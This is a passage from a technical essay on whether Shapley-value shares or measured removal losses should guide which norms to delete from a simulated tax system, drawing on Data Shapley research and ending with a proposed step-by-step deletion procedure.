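Both the share and the removal loss keep the remaining norms at settings that the search chose for the full set. A government that repealed one norm would probably adjust the others. To take this into account, the designer can define a different game, in which each coalition's score is the best alignment that its norms can achieve:

$$w(S) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta_S} \mathrm{Algn}_{\theta,\,v}$$

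Here $\Theta_S$ contains all the legal norm sets in which the norms outside $S$ are at the baseline. Neither paper by Montes and Sierra defines this game, but all its components come from those papers.

In a hypothetical example, a search tunes a tax norm and a redistribution norm together. The resulting tax rates are so high that they do little good without redistribution, but more moderate rates would work fairly well alone.

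| | Settings kept | Settings re-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Neither norm | 0 | 0 |
| Tax only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Redistribution only | 0 | 0 |
| Both norms | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Share of the tax** | **0.40** | **0.55** |
| **Share of redistribution** | **0.30** | **0.15** |
| **Loss from removing redistribution** | **0.6** | **0.3** |

The shares in each column add up to the same gain of 0.7, because re-tuning cannot improve the full set if it is already optimal, and there is nothing to tune when every norm is at the baseline. Re-tuning halves both the credit for redistribution and the loss from removing it.

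The re-tuned game is monotone. If coalition $T$ contains all the norms in $S$ and some extra ones, the designer can leave the extra norms at their baseline settings, so every norm set available to $S$ is also available to $T$. The best result for $T$ is therefore at least as good as the best result for $S$.

A share of zero then identifies a null norm, which was not true of the original game. Whichever other norms are in force, the designer can do equally well without a null norm. The designer can also remove several null norms at once, because each adds nothing to any coalition, including one that lacks the other null norms. Audits and reports are not null norms, since each is useful when the other is absent.

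Monotonicity also means that deleting norms can never raise the best achievable alignment. A designer therefore needs a reason other than the alignment score to delete a norm, such as the cost of enforcing it or the freedom it takes away. The designer should decide in advance how much alignment to give up for one fewer norm.

If the full set is optimal, the loss after re-tuning lies between zero and the ordinary removal loss:

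$$0 \;\le\; w(N) - w(N \setminus G) \;\le\; \mathrm{Algn}_{N,\,v} - \mathrm{Algn}_{N \setminus G,\,v}$$

A small removal loss is therefore enough to show that a group of norms is dispensable, without re-tuning the others. Re-tuning matters when the removal loss is large, because adjusting the remaining norms may compensate for the loss.

Detection in the equality set may be such a case. Removing it lowers alignment by an estimated 0.16, because undetected evaders become rich. A designer could then cut the richest group's share of the fund, so that evaders who reached that group would receive less. This would probably recover part of the loss, but it would also take money from the honest taxpayers in that group.

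The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The designer needs a new search for every coalition except the baseline, which has nothing to tune, and the full set, which the original search covered. That means 14 new searches for four norms and 1,022 for ten. In the tax model, one search can take up to 25 million runs, so 14 could take 350 million. If the fine is a fraction of the evaded tax, many coalitions are equivalent and five new searches are enough, but they could still take 125 million runs, compared with 8,000 for the ordinary shares.

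The genetic algorithm also has to find good settings for each coalition. If it does badly on a large coalition, that coalition can appear worse than a smaller one inside it, and the game is then no longer monotone. The designer can prevent this by starting each search with the best settings found for the smaller coalitions. Montes and Sierra's algorithm would not lose these settings, because it carries its five best norm sets over from round to round.

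A search also compares thousands of noisy estimates and keeps the highest, which is probably high partly by luck. The designer should therefore re-estimate each winner's alignment with new runs and use only the new estimate.

Montes and Sierra consider a faster search for monotone norm sets, which would start from the baseline and tune one parameter at a time. They decide against it because nobody can know in advance that the optimal norm set will be monotone. The search could fail even if it were. The set of audits, fines and reports is monotone, but no single norm in it changes anything by itself, so a search that adjusted one at a time would never leave the baseline. For the same reason, a designer who re-tunes the set after a deletion should adjust all the remaining norms together.

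### Evidence from choosing features and training data

Machine learning researchers have tried using Shapley values for similar decisions, such as which input features a model should use or which examples it should learn from. Their results apply to norms only by analogy, but some come from controlled tests.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley Values for Feature Selection*, question the practice of keeping the features with the highest Shapley values. They use small counterexamples to show that the Shapley axioms can work against the purpose of feature selection. In one example, three passengers share a taxi whose fare depends only on the longest trip. They would pay 3, 7 and 10 if they travelled alone, so their Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6.

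The size of a group's credit is no guide to how much would be lost by removing the group. The passenger with the longest trip accounts for the whole fare of 10, yet the other two get 40% of the credit. If these passengers were norms, the designer could delete those two without losing anything. Audits and reports together get only a third of the credit, but deleting both would lose everything.

Shapley-based selection sometimes works. SAGE, a method that credits features for helping a model predict accurately, did well in two of three simulated tests by Fryer and colleagues.

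*Explaining by Removing* (2020) distinguishes selection methods, which return the best coalition, from credit methods, which return a number for each player. This distinction helps explain the mixed results. Because a selection method does not give each player a number, the Shapley axioms do not apply to it directly, though some have counterparts. For example, if a player never contributes anything, there must be a best coalition that leaves it out. But unlike the original axioms, which single out the Shapley value, these counterparts do not single out one selection method.

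*Feature Importance* (2023) compares Shapley values with LOCO, which leaves out one feature, refits the model and measures how much worse it predicts. The equivalent for norms is the removal loss after the remaining norms are re-tuned. Both measures can understate the importance of correlated features. *Feature Importance* also questions why a feature's importance should depend on every possible smaller model. That objection is stronger for deletion than for credit, because a government considering the repeal of one norm has no plans to enact most of the coalitions that the Shapley value averages over.

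A null norm always gets a share of zero when the baseline is fixed. The shares therefore avoid the objection in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), which warns that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant variables, undermining their use in variable selection.

The most detailed evidence comes from work on training data. Data Shapley treats each training example as a player and the accuracy of the trained model as the score. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that, without assumptions about the score, selecting data by Shapley values can be no better than selecting it at random.

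A rule that uses only the Shapley values to judge which of two subsets, X or Y, has the higher score can do no better in the worst case than a coin toss. Its worst accuracy over all cases in which X scores at least as high as Y, plus its worst accuracy over all cases in which Y scores higher, is at most 1, and a coin toss already achieves 1. This limit exists because very different games can have identical Shapley values.

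In one example, three clients contribute training data from three sources. In the first version, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 have the same data, which covers two of the sources, and client 3 covers the third. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both versions, but clients 1 and 3 together score 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second. The pair's score therefore can't be worked out from the Shapley values.

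The result also applies to scores based on leaving out one example at a time, which correspond to removal losses. A removal loss measures how much alignment falls when one norm is removed, but a list of these losses does not determine the effect of removing two norms together.

Duplicates can also push a useful norm to the bottom of the ranking. In an invented example, either of two duplicate norms raises alignment by 0.6, and having both adds nothing more. An independent norm always adds 0.2. The shares are 0.3 for each duplicate and 0.2 for the independent norm, so a designer who kept the two norms with the highest shares would keep both duplicates and gain only 0.6 in alignment. Keeping one duplicate and the independent norm would gain 0.8. The designer could identify a duplicate as the right norm to delete from the removal losses, which are zero for each duplicate and 0.2 for the independent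 norm.

### When selection by Shapley value works

Wang and colleagues also identified conditions under which Data Shapley picks the best subset. One is that the data consist of good and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score. If there are $k$ good examples, the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values then form a best subset of that size.

They tested this on several datasets with logistic regression, a simple classification method. They deliberately mislabelled some of the examples and estimated the Shapley values from 40,000 evaluations. For comparison, they evaluated 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, the subsets chosen by Shapley value were slightly better or worse than the average random subset, and much worse than the best random one. When many labels were wrong, the subsets chosen by Shapley value matched or beat the best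 random subset.

For norms, the equivalent of a mislabelled example is a rule that does harm alongside almost any combination of other rules. A successful search is unlikely to leave such a rule in place, because it could have set the rule to its baseline instead. The norm sets that Montes and Sierra analyse therefore resemble the clean data, for which selection by Shapley value worked badly. The method might be more useful for a legal code written over many years, where some rules may be plainly harmful.

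A broader condition covers scores of the form

$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

where $f$ never falls as its input rises. In words, each player is worth a fixed number of points, and the score depends only on the total. Wang and colleagues proved that for such scores, the highest Shapley values identify a best subset of every size.

Audits, fines and reports meet this condition. Their alignments can be reproduced by giving fines two points and audits and reports one each, and requiring three points for a set of norms to work. A designer who keeps the two norms with the highest shares will keep fines and either audits or reports, which preserves the whole gain. Keeping only the norm with the highest share loses the gain, because fines do not work alone. The ranking selects the best possible set of each size, but it does not show how many norms to keep.

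The condition fails for the fairness set in the tax model. If the score depends on a total of points, a norm cannot lower the score in one coalition and raise it in another, but the tax rates do both, depending on whether detection is in force. The same is true of the set found for equality and fairness combined, so the guarantee applies to neither set.

Where the condition holds only roughly, Wang and colleagues suggest fitting such a formula to the sampled coalitions and checking how well it predicts the coalitions' scores. They made 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half the labels wrong, and selected 10% to 70% of the examples. Data Shapley did better where the formula fitted well, and its results were unpredictable where it fitted poorly. They are less sure that this check works for comparing datasets from different fields.

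A designer could run the same check on coalitions left over from estimating the shares, but would first need to average many runs of each coalition. With only one run each, noise in the scores would make even a correct formula appear to fit badly.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, propose a remedy instead of a test. They argue that a single Shapley value does not show what a training example is good for. Two examples can have the same value although one helps the model recognise cats and the other dogs. Selecting the examples with the highest values can therefore produce duplicates, or examples from only one class. They also report a 2025 finding by Chi and colleagues that selection by Shapley value works well when the score is close to additive.

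The NASH method calculates a separate Shapley value for each training example on every test case. It then selects examples one at a time. For each test case, it adds up the Shapley values of the examples selected so far and applies a function that flattens out as the total grows, so more help with a case the model probably already gets right counts for little.

In experiments, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size, on both clean data and data with wrong labels. The tasks ranged from logistic regression to fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model. Computing the separate values takes almost no additional computation, because measuring average accuracy already produces the result for each case. Once the values were available, selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training examples took about 53 seconds.

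Designers of norms could imitate this by keeping separate shares for each value, each wealth group or different starting states. A norm that served a group no other norm served would then no longer look like a duplicate. However, the theory behind NASH assumes that a training example never helps with a given test case in one selection and harms it in another. Tian and colleagues found few violations of this assumption in their data. The tax rates violate this assumption for fairness, so designers who split the score would still need to test deletions directly.

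### Other ways to revise norms

A designer may want to adjust a norm rather than remove it. The shares are not suited to this because they compare the norm's current settings only with the baseline, not with the settings in between. For example, a fine of 60% might have a share of 0.2 even though a fine of 40% would give higher alignment. The positive share could lead a designer to keep the fine or even raise it. Simulating a few other fines would show whether changing it improves alignment.

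Montes and Sierra cite work from 2013 in which Javier Morales and colleagues revise norms by watching a running society instead of simulating alternatives. They score each norm for effectiveness, meaning how well obeying it prevents conflicts, and for necessity, meaning how often breaking it leads to conflicts. A norm that scores badly becomes a candidate for change or removal.

These scores are much easier to compute than Shapley shares because every act of obedience or violation provides data, without running the society under each coalition. But necessity can only be measured if some agents break the norm. In the tax model, no agent can disobey the redistribution norm, so there would be no violations. A few violations also may not show what would happen if the norm disappeared for everyone.

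Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz likewise use data from a running system. They learn how obeying or breaking the norms relates to the system's objectives, and revise norms or sanctions accordingly. Such data can mislead because the agents who obey may differ from those who do not. If careful drivers respect a speed limit and also keep their distance, obedience will correlate with fewer accidents even if the limit does nothing. Removing the limit in a simulation avoids this confusion, provided the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

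In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026), Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues observe that methods of revising norms are often based only on effectiveness or compliance, not on whether the norms serve people's values. Compliance can be high simply because people fear the penalty. A norm can also outlive its purpose, as a vaccination requirement does if it stays in force after a pandemic ends.

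Ajmeri and colleagues call for a process that starts by diagnosing which norms or agents contribute to the misalignment. Designers would then search for revisions, such as different conditions or sanctions, and the people affected would help choose among them. Shapley shares or removal losses could help with the diagnosis, since both measure a norm's effect on a value rather than how many people obey it.

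The diagnosis that Ajmeri and colleagues want should also separate lasting problems from temporary ones. To see whether a norm's harm persists, a designer would have to calculate the shares for runs of several lengths. Ajmeri and colleagues also warn that people may fail to coordinate if norms change too quickly. A loop that revised norms after every small change in the shares could do harm that would not appear in any alignment figure.

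### A procedure for checking deletions

The evidence suggests using measured losses to decide which norms to delete, and using the shares for explanation. The following procedure is a proposal based on the arguments above, and nobody appears to have tested it on norms.

1. **Measure the removal loss of every norm.** Reset each norm in turn to whatever would apply if the authority repealed it, which may differ from the baseline used for the shares. With 20 norms and 5,000 runs per alignment, this takes 105,000 runs, and the standard error of each loss is at most 0.02. Using the same random draws for each comparison would usually reduce it further.
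2. **Shortlist the norms with small losses, whatever their shares.** If removing a norm appears to raise alignment, repeat the measurement with new runs. If the rise is real, resume the search from the better norm set before deleting anything else.
3. **Measure the loss for every group of norms on the shortlist.** Six norms have 63 such groups, so the designer needs 64 alignments including that of the full set, or 320,000 runs. This would reveal that audits and reports can replace each other.
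4. **Re-tune the remaining norms where a deletion is desirable but too costly.** Each search could take millions of runs, so this makes sense only for a few groups. Estimate the result again with new runs before comparing it with the full set.
5. **Score the smaller norm set for every value that matters, and compare it with the full set on the same values.** If re-tuning has changed the settings, repeat this step for the new norm set.

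The fine in the equality set shows why the final comparison is necessary. Its removal loss for equality is at most about 0.04, so it would make the shortlist. But without the fine, a caught evader would pay only the tax that everyone else pays, which would probably reduce the set's fairness below its current -0.28. Montes and Sierra calculated this set's shares only for equality, so their results cannot show by how much.
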